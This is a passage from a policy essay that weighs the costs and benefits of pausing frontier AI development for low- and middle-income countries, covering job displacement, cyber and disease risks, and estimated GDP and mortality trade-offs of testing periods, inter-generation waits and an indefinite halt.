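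People who face few of these obstacles have more to lose from a pause. A software developer in Nairobi or a hospital in Delhi could use a better model the day it came out. Future models might also remove some of the obstacles, for instance by understanding speech in languages with little written material online.

The World Bank and IMF researchers warn that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Schindler and colleagues think the main danger for sub-Saharan Africa is irrelevance rather than disruption. If current trends continue, the World Bank expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones, and it attributes about two-thirds of the difference to faster adoption. A pause in developing new models could narrow the gap, because poorer countries could catch up while rich countries were limited to existing models. But narrowing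 the gap would not by itself make anyone in Ethiopia better off. If leading companies also restricted access to their best existing models, the pause would become the "gatekeeping" that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about.

### Which dangers would hit poorer countries hardest

A pause on frontier AI would not prevent some of the harm to poorer countries, because that harm comes from the spread of existing models. Call centres and back-office services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, and these models can already do part of their work. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. In South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20 percent.

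The evidence does not show that poorer countries are losing more work overall than richer ones. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies found that they fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release, while the fall elsewhere was much smaller and statistically uncertain. Some research suggests that AI increases outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive. Losses could still matter a great deal to particular countries. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. A pause might delay the automation of harder work, but it would not bring back jobs that current models have replaced.

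Disinformation also spreads with existing tools. In 2025 Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for half as many people. Africa's defences are therefore weaker, but these counts don't measure how much damage false stories do in either place.

A frontier pause could offer more protection against cyberattacks, because each new model may help attackers find weaknesses faster. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its ministries. This happened before ChatGPT existed, so it shows how badly an attack can hurt a government with weak defences, but not how much AI adds to the danger. Africa has more than half of the world's registered mobile money accounts, and an attack on those services could leave people unable to buy food. But rich countries have more connected systems to attack, and nobody has shown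 whether rich or poor countries would lose more. Restricting a dangerous model to trusted defenders helps a Kenyan bank only if the bank, or the company that protects it, is among them.

The case that an engineered disease would hit poorer countries hardest rests almost entirely on argument, because no known epidemic has come from AI. Countries with few doctors and laboratories would detect an outbreak later and treat fewer of the sick, and in a global emergency richer countries could outbid them for vaccines. Their younger populations gave them some protection against Covid-19, but might not protect them against a designed virus.

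If AI could cause human extinction, a pause that prevented it would mostly save people in low- and middle-income countries, which have 6.8 billion inhabitants, about four-fifths of humanity. The claim that AI could cause extinction depends on arguments about the behavior of far more capable systems and on experiments with weaker ones.

### Three lengths of delay

The IMF's high-adoption scenario allows a rough comparison of policies, assuming that its 4 percent gain builds up evenly over ten years and that a new generation of frontier models would normally appear every 12 months. The middle column shows the losses if every gain had to wait for new models, which is an extreme assumption. The last column shows the losses if only a seventh of the gain had to wait, the share that comes from sectors AI barely reaches now.

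| Policy | Delay after ten years | GDP lost in year ten, if all gains wait | GDP lost in year ten, if a seventh wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of testing before each release | 1 month | 0.03% | Less than 0.01% |
| A 75-day wait before work starts on each new generation | 21 months | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| An indefinite halt | 10 years | 4% | 0.6% |

Testing causes so little delay because developers can start on the next model while evaluators examine the last one. It could also benefit poorer countries directly if evaluators tried models on local languages and patients. Such tests might have exposed the faults in the British and Nigerian tools before anyone relied on them. But the rules would have to exempt small models, or African start-ups that pose no catastrophic risk could have to pay for testing.

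A wait between AI generations sets development back more than it seems to, because the delays add up. Seventy-five days is the middle of the range that Anthropic's chief executive proposed. If a wait of that length stretched each cycle from 12 months to about 14.5, developers would produce about eight generations in a decade instead of ten. With a new generation every six months, the same wait would put them nearly three years behind after a decade. The delay would be shorter if developers could do some of the work during the wait.

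Of the three, only an indefinite halt could deprive poorer countries of a large share of the benefits they hope for. Like degrowth, it would also reduce some of their exports. Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand sell electronics for AI, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines about half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in advanced chips. These sales would shrink but not disappear, because spreading existing AI also requires chips. The larger loss would be in discoveries, which the table leaves out.

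Suppose that more capable AI would lead to treatments that save 500,000 lives a year in low- and middle-income countries. Counting only lives there, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If AI would instead prevent nearly all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 140. Either way, each additional year of delay is justified only if it reduces the risk further. Poorer countries would therefore have good reason to ask what safety researchers expected to achieve in each added year, and what result would end the delay.
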